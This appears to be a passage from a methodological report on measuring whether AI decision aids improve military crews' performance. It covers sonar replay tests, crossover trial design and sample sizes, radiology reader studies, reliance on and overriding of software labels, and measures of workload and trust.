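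DOT&E pointed out a flaw in the Navy's measure in fiscal 2012. Because the clock starts when the signal reaches the screen, a sonar that picks up submarines only at short range can score better than one that picks them up far away. Suppose the old version first shows a submarine 10 minutes into a recording and the operator detects it at 14 minutes. The new version shows it at 4 minutes and the operator detects it at 10. The new version scores worse, 6 minutes to 4, although its operator detected the submarine 4 minutes sooner. In a replay test, the tester can avoid this by starting the clock at the same point in the recording for both versions.

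The result for the arrays may reflect this flaw. Type A usually detects targets at longer range than type B, so its signals are likely to be faint when they first appear. Its median detection time was twice as long as type B's, but that doesn't show that type A is worse. DOT&E was still asking the Navy for a more mission-oriented measure in fiscal 2016 and 2017.

Old recordings also lack data from new sensors. In 2021 the Navy began fitting Ohio-class submarines with a new sonar on the hull, the Large Vertical Array. Testers have to collect new recordings at sea to get data from it.

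### The later tests

The Navy used the method again between August and December 2016 to compare the 2013 version with the 2011 version, partly to cover environments that were not available for testing at sea. The test used 60 recordings of foreign submarines and 20 operators from the fleet. Operators detected and classified submarines faster with the 2013 version.

The Navy also tested the 2013 version at sea for four days in January 2017, off Southern California, against an American submarine acting as an advanced enemy. The crew did no worse than crews using the previous version. But the Navy had tested that version in a very different environment, so DOT&E couldn't say with confidence whether the new one was better. The Navy scheduled a test in crowded waters three times that year and cancelled it each time, because of bad weather, unplanned maintenance or a more urgent task for the submarine.

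In June 2018 DOT&E reported that the 2013 version performed better than the 2011 version and reduced operators' workload. It recommended that the Navy continue replay tests to supplement tests at sea. That month the Navy began comparing the 2015 version with the 2013 version, again with 20 operators. DOT&E sent Congress an interim report on the 2015 version in May 2021.

A replay test of the 2017 and 2019 versions began in January 2022, but the Navy completed only part of it that year because of poor connections between its laboratories in Newport, Rhode Island, and Fall River, Massachusetts. According to DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)*, there was too little data for even a preliminary assessment, although the Navy had been installing the two versions on submarines since August 2019 and November 2020, respectively.

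DOT&E's *FY 2023 Annual Report*, *FY 2024 Annual Report* and *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) have no entry for A-RCI. Neither DOT&E's *Oversight List* (2023) nor the 2025 list names the system separately, but both include the Virginia-class submarine, so DOT&E may now oversee the sonar as part of that programme.

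## Assigning crews and deciding how many runs

Sonar operators and tank crews vary in skill. A tester has to keep those differences from being mistaken for an effect of the software, and this largely determines how many crews a trial needs. Suppose an engagement is one encounter with the enemy that ends in success or failure, and tank crews without AI succeed in 70% of them. Each crew will do 20 engagements in each arm it serves in. The army wants a trial that will probably detect a 10-point rise in the success rate, to 80%, if the software produces one.

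### Why the crew is the unit to repeat

Each arm needs more than one crew, however many engagements each crew does. With only one crew per arm, even after 200 engagements each, the tester could not tell whether a difference in results came from the AI or from one crew having a better gunner. The Army's comparison of one Land Warrior squad with one conventional squad had this weakness. Freeman, Avery and Wojton (2017), in *Users Are Part of the System*, recommend including users in the experimental design even for software tests, because users make errors that can cause results to vary even when the program always behaves the same way.

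The *within-crew correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between crews. It would be 0 if all crews were equally good, and 1 if each crew either always succeeded or always failed. Here it is 0.06. Even this small value means crews' true success rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so roughly a third of crews would be below 59% or above 81%.

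The result of a single engagement has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If a crew's engagements were independent, the variance of its average would be 0.21/20. Because they are not, the tester has to multiply this by the *design effect*:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.06 = 2.14

The variance of a crew's average is then 0.0225, so its standard deviation is about 15 points. One crew's 20 engagements give about as much information as nine engagements by nine different crews. If the software had no effect, a trial with one crew per arm would still show a gap of 10 points or more between the arms nearly two times in three.

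The usual formula for the number of crews is

crews per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/10)² ≈ 36

Here 15 is the standard deviation and 10 is the uplift to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power.

A tester who treated every engagement as independent would wrongly calculate that 17 crews per arm were enough. If the tester also analysed the results on that assumption, software with no effect would appear to make a statistically significant difference, for better or worse, in about 18% of trials.

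Adding engagements helps much less than adding crews:

| Engagements per crew | Crews needed per arm | Engagements per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 510 |
| 20 | 36 | 720 |
| 40 | 28 | 1,120 |
| Unlimited | 20 | Unlimited |

The tester also has to guess ρ before the trial, which *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* notes is hard without existing data. The guess affects how many crews the trial needs. If ρ were 0.15, it would need 64 per arm. Unit training records may provide a rough figure if they show each crew's results separately.

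### Separate groups or a crossover

With separate groups, the trial needs 72 crews, far more than most testers will get. The main alternative is a *crossover*, in which every crew works in both arms and the tester compares each crew with itself. A crew with a brilliant gunner has him in both arms, so his skill does not distort the comparison.

Medical researchers use this design when they have to assign whole hospitals or wards to a treatment. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a design effect for it, which in this example is

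1 + 19ρ − 20η

where η is the correlation between a crew's results in one arm and its results in the other. If a crew's advantage or disadvantage is the same in both arms, η equals ρ and the design effect is 0.94 instead of 2.14. The difference between a crew's two averages then has a standard deviation of about 14 points.

| | Separate groups | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 15 points, for crew averages | 14 points, for differences within a crew |
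| Crews | 72 (36 per arm) | 16 |
| Engagements in total | 1,440 | 640 |

These figures are slightly too low because the formula assumes the tester already knows the standard deviation rather than estimating it from the trial. Correcting for this raises the number of crews needed from 16 to 18 for the crossover and from 36 to 37 per arm for the separate groups.

The correction matters much more in a very small trial. With four crews in a crossover, the simple formula suggests the trial could detect an uplift of about 20 points. The corrected figure is about 30 points, which would mean raising the success rate from 70% to 100%. Crews vary less when their success rates are near 100%, and allowing for that lowers the figure to about 24 points. A four-crew trial could therefore reliably detect the software's benefit only if it raised the success rate from 70% to at least about 94%.

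The calculations for the larger trials also assume that results vary equally in both arms, but results from crews who succeed 80% of the time vary a little less than results from crews who succeed 70% of the time. The assumption is therefore conservative, and allowing for the difference would reduce the requirement to 32 crews per arm, or 14 in a crossover.

Assuming that a crew's advantage is the same in both arms is riskier. It implies that the software helps every crew equally, but it may well help a weak gunner more than a strong one. If η were 0.03, half of ρ, the crossover would need 26 crews instead of 16.

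*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* shows how uneven the benefit can be. Three radiologists looked for a type of bowel obstruction in children's X-rays, with and without AI. Their average specificity (the share of healthy children they correctly cleared) rose by 15.9 points with the AI. But one radiologist, who had started at only 55%, improved by 37.6 points and accounted for almost four-fifths of the average gain. If a different radiologist had taken their place, the study might have found a much smaller benefit.

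### Learning and carry-over

A crossover has its own weakness because crews change between their first and second sessions as they get used to the range, the scoring and the enemy's habits. Suppose this practice adds 6 points to the second session, and the software's true uplift is 10 points.

| Order | First session | Second session | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, then aided | 70% | 86% | 16 points |
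| Aided, then unaided | 80% | 76% | 4 points |

If every crew worked unaided first, the tester would report an uplift of 16 points. If the tester randomly assigns half the crews to start unaided and half to start with the AI, the two errors cancel and the average uplift is 10 points. In the Air Force's first DASH event, all the battle managers used their existing tools first, so the errors could not cancel.

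Balancing the order doesn't remove *carry-over*, in which working in one arm changes how a crew later performs in the other. For example, the software may teach crews where vehicles tend to hide, and they may keep 4 points of that benefit when they later work without it. The crews who started with the AI would then score 80% in both sessions, and the average measured uplift would fall from 10 points to 8. Carry-over can also exaggerate the uplift, if crews get out of the habit of searching for themselves and do worse without the software.

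It is better to prevent carry-over than to look for it afterwards. The tester could look for it by adding up each crew's two scores and comparing crews who started in different arms, but differences between crews don't cancel in a sum. With eight crews in each order, the standard error of this comparison would be about 13 points, so a carry-over of 4 points would be too small to detect. To prevent carry-over, the tester can give crews unscored practice in each arm just before they begin it and leave a gap between the sessions. If the aided arm involves new tactics that crews can't forget, separate groups may be better despite their drawbacks.

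The opposing force and the range staff also learn during a test, and the weather changes. In 2002 the US Army was preparing to compare a brigade equipped with the Stryker, a new wheeled armoured vehicle, with a light infantry brigade. It planned to hold each force's mock battles in a different season. A panel of the National Academies (2002), which advise the US government on science, warned that this "totally confounds" the time of year with the difference between the forces. The panel thought foliage, light and weather might affect the results more than the forces' abilities did. It recommended mixing the two forces' battles over time, which would also spread any learning by either side across both arms of the comparison.

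### Matched scenarios and slow swaps

A crew that has already driven into an ambush will remember where it was, so it can't do the same engagement twice. The tester needs two sets of scenarios, X and Y, that are about equally difficult but have different routes and enemy positions. They will never match exactly, so each set should appear equally often in each arm and in each session:

| Crews | First session | Second session |
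|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Unaided, set X | Aided, set Y |
| 5 to 8 | Unaided, set Y | Aided, set X |
| 9 to 12 | Aided, set X | Unaided, set Y |
| 13 to 16 | Aided, set Y | Unaided, set X |

If set Y is 8 points harder, it lowers both arms' scores by the same amount. The tester should assign crews to the four rows at random. Each row needs the same number of crews, so a tester who needs 18 should ask for 20. Crews also talk to each other, so those who go last may know where the enemy is. Varying the enemy's positions within each set makes such tips less useful.

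When equipment takes a long time to swap, as the sonar laboratory's software did, the tester can reduce swaps by fitting half the vehicles with the AI and having crews change vehicles. This mixes up the AI's effect with that of any faults in particular vehicles, unless the vehicles rotate as well. Switching more often gives better protection against changes in the weather or the enemy, but it takes more time. *Optimal design of cluster randomized crossover trials with a continuous outcome* examines how many periods and switches to use when the number of groups or the budget is fixed.

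Suppose each crew has seven days on the range, does 10 engagements a day and loses a day to each swap. One swap leaves six days, enough for 30 engagements per arm, while three swaps leave four days, enough for 20. By the simple formula, the trial would need 11 crews with one swap each and 16 with three. One swap per crew is probably the better choice here if different crews swap on different days, so that both arms always have crews on the range.

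### Crews know which arm they are in

A gunner knows when he is using the software because he can see boxes on his display, whereas patients in a drug trial don't know whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill. The gunner may try harder with the new equipment because it is exciting, or without it because he doesn't want a computer to beat him. No calculation can separate these reactions from the effect of the software.

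A tester can limit the bias that comes from people knowing which arm is being tested. Scorers should not know which arm they are judging, as in the Army's CADET experiment. The opposing force shouldn't know either, if the vehicles look the same from outside. If crews don't need the software for planning, the tester can wait until just before the engagement to tell them which arm they are in, so that they prepare equally well for both. Crews also shouldn't see running totals for the two arms, because they would then know what result to expect.

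When a trial compares two versions of the same software with identical displays, the tester can sometimes conceal from crews which version they have. Crews may still guess from the software's mistakes, so the tester should ask them afterwards which version they think they had and report how often they were right.

### Separating crew, scenario and arm

The simplest analysis of a balanced crossover takes each crew's aided average minus its unaided average, and tests whether these 16 differences are above zero on average. It is hard to get badly wrong, but it can't show which conditions mattered, and it copes poorly when bad weather cancels some of the engagements. A *mixed model* can handle both. For each engagement it estimates

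log-odds of success = baseline + arm + session + conditions + (arm × conditions) + crew + (crew × arm) + scenario

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Using them keeps predicted success rates between 0% and 100%. Arm, session and conditions are *fixed effects*, whose individual effects the tester wants to estimate. Crew and scenario are *random effects*. The model treats the 16 crews as a sample from all the crews who might use the equipment and estimates how much such crews vary. It does the same for scenarios.

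Because every crew appears in both arms and both arms include every set of scenarios, the model can separate these effects. If strong crews had done all the aided engagements, no model could separate their skill from the software's contribution.

The crew × arm term allows the software to help some crews more than others. If the term were left out because there were few crews, and η were really 0.03, software with no average benefit would show a significant average effect in about 12% of trials instead of 5%. In simulations, *The Effects of Misspecifying the Random Part of Multilevel Models* found that treating a varying effect as constant distorted its standard error.

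Mixed models were designed for larger samples than most military trials can provide. Maas and Hox (2004) reviewed simulations and concluded that standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, and that the number of groups matters more than the number of people in each. Pinelis, Carter and Wojton (2018), in *The Effect of Extremes in Small Sample Size on Simple Mixed Models*, found that analysts can sometimes use smaller samples than earlier work suggested, if they correct for the extra false positives. A sensible tester would also run the simple analysis, and be suspicious if the two analyses give different average uplifts.

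### Why the average can mislead

An average uplift of 10 points could come from software that adds 10 points everywhere. It could also come from software that raises success from 70% to 92% in open country and lowers it from 70% to 68% in forest, if half the engagements take place in each. The arm × conditions term in the model measures this second pattern, which is called an interaction.

The interaction may matter more to the buyer than the average. An army that expects to do 80% of its fighting in forest would gain less than 3 points overall from this software. Its crews would do better if they switched the software off in forest, and the software's developers would know what to fix. The average depends on the mix of conditions the tester chose, so it applies to another mix only if there is no interaction.

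An interaction, such as a difference in uplift between forest and open country, is harder to detect than an average uplift. Each terrain's uplift is estimated from half the engagements, and subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances. The difference therefore has four times the variance of the average uplift, so a test with enough crews to detect an average uplift of 10 points, here 16, can only detect a difference of about 20 points between terrains. The test would probably detect the 24-point difference in this example, but it would need about 62 crews to detect a 10-point difference.

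Testers don't have the resources to look for every interaction, so before the trial they should name the one or two most likely to change the decision. Earlier tests and simulations can help them choose. The Stryker plan made little use of such information except in its power calculations, according to the National Academies' *Improved Operational Testing and Evaluation*. On analysing the results, the panel asked where the Stryker force would have the greatest advantage, and warned against "rolling up" many measures into a few summaries. It also distinguished between learning from a study and confirming a result. An unexpected interaction in the data counts as learning, and confirming it takes new runs.

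### How radiology tests readers with software

Radiologists have dealt with a similar problem for years. Software marks possible tumours on a scan, a radiologist decides what to do about them, and the buyer wants to know whether the radiologist does better with the marks. The standard approach is a *multi-reader, multi-case* study, in which several radiologists ("readers") interpret many scans ("cases") with and without the software.

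The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, recommends this approach in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). The guidance isn't binding, but regulations require manufacturers of some kinds of detection software to show that it improves readers' performance. The Pentagon has no such general rule for AI components.

In a *fully crossed* study, every reader interprets every case, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. For software that readers can consult while interpreting a scan, the FDA describes a crossover design in which each reader interprets half the cases unaided and half aided, waits at least four weeks to forget them, and then interprets them all again with the conditions reversed. The confidence interval must account for variation among both readers and cases, because a different set of either would have given a different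 result. In separate guidance, the FDA recommends measuring how the software performs "in the absence of any interaction with a clinician". A manufacturer who follows both documents therefore measures H, T and A.

Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, used this method with 61 readers from 17 countries and 360 prostate scans. They divided the scans into six sets of 60 and gave each set to 8 to 11 readers. Each reader interpreted their 60 scans with and without AI, four weeks apart and in a different order. The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen patient with significant cancer as more suspicious than one without it. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement.

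| | Area under the curve | Equivalent d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Readers alone (H) | 0.882 | 1.7 |
| Readers with AI (T) | 0.916 | 1.9 |
| AI alone (A) | 0.947 | 2.3 |

(The d′ values come from a standard conversion that assumes two bell curves of equal width.)

The AI raised readers' performance by 0.034, but readers with AI still did worse than the AI alone. Less experienced readers gained about three times as much as experts (0.053 against 0.018), so the result depended heavily on which readers took part. Readers had practised on only six scans, and Twilt and colleagues suggest that more training might have helped them use the AI better. The researchers also chose an AI system that had already done well on scans from the same patient collection, so its lead might be smaller on scans from other collections.

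A less careful radiology study, *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), had all six radiologists interpret the scans unaided first and with AI two weeks later. Any benefit from having seen the scans before would therefore count as a benefit of the AI.

### What carries over to military crews

A replay test can copy nearly all of this. The sonar operators' recordings take the place of scans, and a tester could give each operator every recording twice, once in each arm, a month apart. Practice recordings must be different from the scored ones, as the FDA recommends for practice scans. The FDA also advises manufacturers to use new readers whenever they reuse test cases, and testers who reuse recordings because they have few should likewise use new operators.

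The FDA's warnings about bias also apply here. Researchers often include a far higher proportion of diseased patients than a hospital would see, and readers who notice may become quicker to report disease. Operators who expect a submarine in most recordings may likewise become quicker to report one.

The FDA also describes a design that needs fewer resources. The reader interprets a scan unaided, records an answer, and then immediately sees the software's marks and may revise it. A tester could do this with a gunner and still images. But the gunner gets extra time with each image, and he may try less hard at first because he knows that help is coming. The FDA suggests withholding the marks in some randomly chosen cases, and telling the reader this only after the first answer.

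The method is much harder to apply to live trials. Every reader sees the same scan, but an enemy who reacts will give each crew a different battle, even in the same scenario. The scenario term in the model then explains less of the variation. Commanders will also rarely release crews for two sessions a month apart, and crews may still remember an ambush after a month.

Twilt and colleagues' readers could also take part online from wherever they worked, whereas every extra tank crew needs a tank, fuel and a range. A crew's members affect each other's work, so the tester can't count the gunner, commander and driver as three separate readers. The military tester does have one advantage, which is knowing where every target was on an instrumented range. Some of the men in the prostate study never had a biopsy, so the researchers relied on at least three years of follow-up to rule out cancer.

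### Reporting an inconclusive result

Many trials will have fewer crews than they need, and their results will often be inconclusive. The worst way to report one is to write that the software made no significant difference, because many readers will take this to mean that it made no difference. Here are two crossovers with the example's standard deviation of 14 points:

| | 8 crews | 16 crews |
|---|---|---|
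| Measured uplift | 6 points | 1 point |
| 95% confidence interval | −6 to 18 points | −6 to 8 points |
| Statistically significant? | No | No |
| Is a 10-point uplift still plausible? | Yes | No |

The trial with 16 crews gave the army a useful answer, because software with the benefit it wanted would probably have done better. The trial with eight crews is inconclusive, because the software could still be well worth buying or slightly harmful. A report should state that range in its first paragraph, next to the improvement the army hoped for. DOT&E described the 2009 sonar as "not improved or degraded" without this information, so a reader can't tell whether the two versions were nearly equal or the test was too small to show a difference.

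The report should also list each crew's two scores. If seven of the eight crews improved and one did much worse, the tester should find out why, but should not drop that crew from the average for doing badly.

It should then say how many more crews a clearer answer would need, which here is about 10. If the tester adds them only because the first result was disappointing, and tests again at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 8%. A tester who plans for a possible second batch from the start can set a stricter threshold for each analysis.

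Earlier data may also help. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes work on combining operational results with those from contractors' tests, developmental tests and simulations. But earlier tests are useful for measuring uplift only if they included people working without the AI.

The National Academies panel advised the Army to draft its Stryker report before the test, with invented results, graphs and recommendations, to find out which data would be missing. A tester of AI could draft three versions, for a clear benefit, a clear lack of benefit and an inconclusive result, and ask the buyer what decision each would lead to. If the buyer would make the same decision in all three cases, the army can skip the trial.

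## Tracing the result to the algorithm, the crew or the tactics

A clear uplift shows that crews do better with the software, but it does not show which improvement the army should pay for next. Developers could make the software more accurate, instructors could teach crews when to overrule it, or crews could work out better tactics for using it. To choose between these, a tester has to know what happened during each engagement, which is hard to reconstruct afterwards if nobody recorded it.

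### What to record in the aided arm

Singh and Szajnfarber point out that testing has concentrated on the equipment's performance and reliability, and not on how it fits in with its operators. A test log can easily have the same bias, with a full record of what the software computed and almost nothing about what the gunner did with it. The tester needs both records, timed by the same clock.

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
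|---|---|
| The software's output and its confidence | The tester can't score the software on the cases that crews faced |
| When the output appeared and when the operator saw it | Advice that came too late to matter looks like advice the operator took |
| What the operator would have done without the output | Agreement looks like influence |
| What the operator finally decided, and what happened next | A wrong decision looks the same as a missed shot |
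| What was really there | Nobody knows whether the operator was right to follow the software |
| Where vehicles went and who searched which area | Better tactics look like better software |

If the software draws a box around a vehicle a tenth of a second before the gunner fires, he had already decided to fire. An evaluator whose log contains only the box and the shot would wrongly count him as following the software. An eye tracker can show when he looked at the box, but not whether he noticed it.

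The tester should save the outputs that crews saw rather than plan to regenerate them later. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists unpredictable outputs and sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons that AI is hard to test. Rerunning the software on a slightly more compressed copy of the video might put the boxes in different places.

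The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) goes further and recommends cognitive instrumentation, in which developers build tools into the system to log its sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. A tester can then distinguish a faulty sensor from a coding error or a gap in the training data. The department warns that this is expensive, can produce an overwhelming amount of data and may still not explain an AI component's behaviour. For a gunner's display, a plain log of outputs, decisions and times should come first, because knowing why the software mistook a rock for a tank doesn't explain why the gunner believed it.

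### Counting when crews follow the software

Suppose crews in the aided arm have 200 engagements. In each, the software labels a vehicle as hostile or friendly, and the crew decides which it is. Because there are only two answers, a crew that overrides a wrong label is always right. Crews without the software decide correctly 70% of the time.

| | Crew followed | Crew overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
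| Software right | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Software wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The crews were right 144 + 16 = 160 times, or 80%, the same as the software alone. Uplift is 10 points and T minus A is zero. The scores match even though the crews overrode 32 labels. Half of those overrides were mistakes, which lowered the team's score by 8 points. Following wrong labels lowered it by another 12.

*Reliance* is how often operators follow the software, counted separately for when it is right and when it is wrong. Here the crews followed 90% of right labels and 60% of wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell good labels from bad. With a for the software's accuracy, f for the share of right labels that crews follow and o for the share of wrong labels that they override,

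T = a × f + (1 − a) × o = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

If there were three or more possible answers, a crew could override a wrong label and still choose wrongly, so the tester would have to count those cases separately.

### What crews would have decided anyway

A crew that follows the software may simply have agreed with it already. To find out, the tester can ask crews for a first judgement before they see the label. Suppose their first judgements are right 70% of the time, whether or not the software is right, and that they never abandon a judgement that the software shares. The 200 engagements would then divide like this:

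| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crew already agreed with the software | 112 | 12 |
| Crew switched to the software's answer | 32 | 12 |
| Crew kept its own, different answer | 16 | 16 |

Crews followed the software 168 times but changed their minds only 44 times. They switched from wrong to right 32 times and from right to wrong 12 times. The net gain of 20 engagements accounts for the 10-point uplift.

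Asking for a first judgement changes how people behave. A gunner who has said "hostile" aloud may defend his answer when the software disagrees. He may also study the picture more carefully than he would in service, where the label is there from the start and might draw his eye to the vehicle or away from it. Or he may give the first answer carelessly, as the FDA warns radiologists may do. Because these effects can shift the result in different directions, the tester can't correct for them with a formula.

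A sensible compromise is to ask crews for a first judgement in a randomly chosen quarter of the cases, and compare their final decisions with those in the other three-quarters. If crews do much better when asked, the army might want to make the question part of its normal drill. But with 50 cases in one group and 150 in the other, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the tester would detect only a large effect.

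Testers can't interrupt a live battle to ask the gunner for his first judgement, but they can look for indirect evidence of it, such as where the gun was pointing before the software's label appeared or what the crew said on the intercom. In a replay test, the operator's answer to the same recording in the unaided arm can stand in for that first judgement. This is only approximate, because people don't always give the same answer twice, so some apparent switches would have happened without the software.

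### Changing one part at a time

With the reliance rates, a tester can estimate what an improvement might achieve.

| Change | Right decisions out of 200 | Team score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 144 + 16 = 160 | 80% |
| Crews override 60% of wrong labels | 144 + 24 = 168 | 84% |
| Software is right 90% of the time, with the same reliance | 162 + 8 = 170 | 85% |
| Both | 162 + 12 = 174 | 87% |

Each extra point of algorithm accuracy adds f − o, or half a point, to the team's score, so an algorithm that is 10 points more accurate improves the team's score by only 5 points.

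These are projections, because no crew has worked under the new conditions. They assume that crews will rely on the new software as much as they did on the old, which is unlikely. Crews who rarely see a mistake may check less. If they followed 95% of the better software's right labels but overrode only 20% of its wrong ones, the team would score 87.5%, more than the projected 85%, even though crews would be catching a smaller share of the errors. But if the new version made unfamiliar mistakes and crews became wary, they might follow only 80% of its right labels. If they still overrode 40% of the wrong ones, the team would score 76%, and the upgrade would have lowered the team's score.

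The projections also assume that crews can spot the software's errors, but crews may make some of the same ones. Suppose unaided crews, working from the same recordings, would be right in only 20 of the 40 cases that the software gets wrong. Aided crews already override it in 16 of those cases. Teaching them when to trust their own judgement could raise this to 20 but not to 24, so the team would reach 82% at most, unless the crews also got better at recognising vehicles.

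The 40% override rate is also imprecise. It comes from only 40 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 55%, and differences between crews would widen that interval. The rate would be even harder to estimate with more accurate software. If the software were right 95% of the time, 200 engagements would include only about 10 errors, too few to show how well crews catch them.

### Why the algorithm has no share of its own

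In the table of projections, training crews to override the software better adds 4 points and upgrading the software adds 5, but doing both adds only 7 because better software leaves the crews fewer errors to catch. The contribution of each therefore depends on the order. The upgrade adds 5 points if it comes before the training and 3 if it comes after, while the training adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second.

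An analyst could average the two orders, crediting the software with 4 points and the training with 3. Game theorists call this the Shapley value. It might be a fair way to divide a bonus between two contractors, but it is a convention for sharing credit, and other conventions would fit the data equally well.

The original 10-point uplift has the same problem. It would disappear if the army removed the software or if crews ignored it. Because the uplift depends on both the algorithm and the crews, a tester can't assign a percentage of it to the algorithm, just as no percentage of a field's area comes from its length. A tester can still answer more specific questions, such as how the score would change if the same crews had a different algorithm, or if different crews had the same one.

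Tactics are a third part, and the reliance table can miss their effect because it covers only what happens after a label appears. A crew with a better drill might win more engagements without identifying vehicles more accurately. If success in battle rises by more than the crews' decisions can explain, new tactics are one possible reason, as they were for the F-15 pilots with Link 16, and chance is another. The tester needs runs that vary the tactics separately to distinguish between them.

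The Department of Defense warns in its autonomy guidebook that one component's performance can affect the behaviour of both people and systems. It also says that test instruments often do not show an autonomous system's priorities and actions clearly enough. This limits how well testers can compare designs that make different trade-offs between human, machine and team performance.

### Testing with a perfect aid and a degraded one

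Testers can replace some of the projections with measurements by adding test conditions. In recordings or on an instrumented range, they know what every vehicle is, so they can control the labels crews see.

| Labels | Accuracy | Projected team score with the same reliance |
|---|---|---|
| The software's own | 80% | 80% |
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| Deliberately degraded | 60% | 70% |

With a perfect aid, crews can make mistakes only by overriding it. If they still reject one right label in ten, the team will score 90%, and improving the aid's accuracy alone is unlikely to raise the score much further. The army would do better to look at the display, the training or the time crews have to decide. If crews score 98%, they have learned to trust the labels, and the projection was too pessimistic. Their behaviour with a perfect aid is a poor guide to how they would treat one that sometimes errs,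 because they have had no errors to catch.

A degraded aid shows what might happen if, for example, the enemy found better camouflage. Its 60% accuracy is also the break-even point in this example, because crews without any software score 70%. If crews with the degraded aid score 76%, they have probably noticed the problem and adjusted, while a score of 70% would suggest that they haven't. The degraded aid also produces 80 wrong labels in 200 engagements instead of 40, so the tester can estimate more precisely how often crews override wrong labels, but the estimate applies only to an aid this unreliable.

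The added errors have to resemble the software's own. Crews will easily notice a "friendly" label on a plainly marked enemy tank in an open field, but they may miss the errors that a camouflage net causes. The best source of realistic errors is the software's mistakes on other recordings. The department's autonomy guidebook recommends failure path testing, in which testers give a system invalid or unexpected inputs to see how it responds. A degraded aid tests the crew's response in the same way.

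Crews may distrust the real software after bad labels have misled them, or trust it too much after working with perfect ones. These runs should therefore come last or use separate crews. They should also never involve live ammunition, because the tester would be deliberately labelling friendly vehicles as hostile.

### A human expert presented as AI

People may treat advice differently just because they think it comes from a machine. Researchers can test this with the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person secretly plays the part of the AI. In one such experiment, partly funded by the US Army and Air Force research organisations, teams did worse with the supposed AI (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025, *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*).

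Three players steered a spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality. One controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed. Each saw only part of the surroundings. A trial had 15 rings, which shrank from 2.5 to 1.5 times the spacecraft's radius, and it ended early if the team missed or hit a ring. In the first phase, ten teams had three participants who were new to the task. In the second phase, 12 teams had two new participants and "Alice", who controlled the speed. An introductory video described Alice as a state-of-the-art AI agent, but she was an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer.

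The score was the number of rings passed, out of a possible 2,025 over three sessions. The all-human teams scored higher (P = 0.0001), even though their third player was a novice and Alice was an expert. The difference was significant for the intermediate rings (P = 0.027) and barely so for the hard ones (P = 0.049), but not for the easy ones (P = 0.44). Participants who flew with Alice pressed their controls more often and talked less. Qin and colleagues think these participants were compensating for what they saw as Alice's shortcomings, and that this disrupted the team's coordination.

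The result doesn't show that calling the expert an AI caused the difference, because no team flew with the same expert introduced as a human. Alice also had a distorted voice, an ordinary monitor instead of a headset, and instructions to behave consistently, any of which could have made her harder to fly with. An expert also may not be the best partner for two novices if she flies too fast for them. Qin and colleagues attribute the result to the AI's limited ability to adapt to its teammates, which is an odd explanation because Alice was a person.

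The groups may also have differed, because they took part in separate phases and people were not randomly assigned to fly with Alice. The researchers also excluded 13 of the 23 all-human teams they had recruited, but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. Of the excluded all-human teams, five had a member who missed a session and eight had technical faults. If the teams that completed every session were also the keenest, the exclusions would favour the all-human side.

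The statistics also fit together poorly. If the scores for the three ring sizes add up to the total, and teams that are good at one size tend to be good at the others, the separate results imply an overall P value no lower than about 0.004, not 0.0001. The all-human teams probably did better, but the size of the gap is uncertain and its cause is unknown.

A military tester could run a cleaner version with recorded images. An expert would label every vehicle in advance, and two randomly chosen groups of crews would see the same labels in the same boxes. The tester would tell one group that the labels came from an analyst and the other that they came from software. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would come from what the crews believed about the source. The tester should tell the crews the truth afterwards, though this may make them suspicious in the next trial.

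### What workload, trust and pilot ratings add

Testers often ask crews how hard they worked and how much they trusted the software. The Department of Defense also calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators" in its manual on operational tests of AI.

These measures can reveal a difference that doesn't show up in the score. Suppose crews score 80% with either of two versions of the gunner's software. On the Bedford scale, which pilots use to rate their workload from 1 to 10, crews give one version a 3, meaning they have enough spare capacity for other tasks, and the other a 7, meaning they have very little. The first version is the better buy, because crews in a war will have jobs that weren't part of the trial.

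But a gunner who has stopped searching the treeline because he trusts the boxes will also report a low workload. The tester has to check which targets the gunner missed to tell this from a real reduction in effort. Workload measures can also disagree with one another, a problem that Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) try to resolve in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* Physiological signs are no easier to interpret. Qin and colleagues found that participants blinked more when they flew with Alice, and suggested that they were either less engaged or under a greater mental load, two problems that a designer would respond to in opposite ways.

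Trust is just as hard to measure. *A Meta-Analysis of HAI Trust Questionnaires* (2023) describes a proliferation of concepts, models and questionnaires whose validation varies greatly. Since 2023, the Pentagon has worked on better measures through a centre for *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability. As part of this work, Short, Cady and colleagues report in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that they measured more than 80 soldiers' trust in AI-enabled weapons, with some of the soldiers taking part in mock battles.

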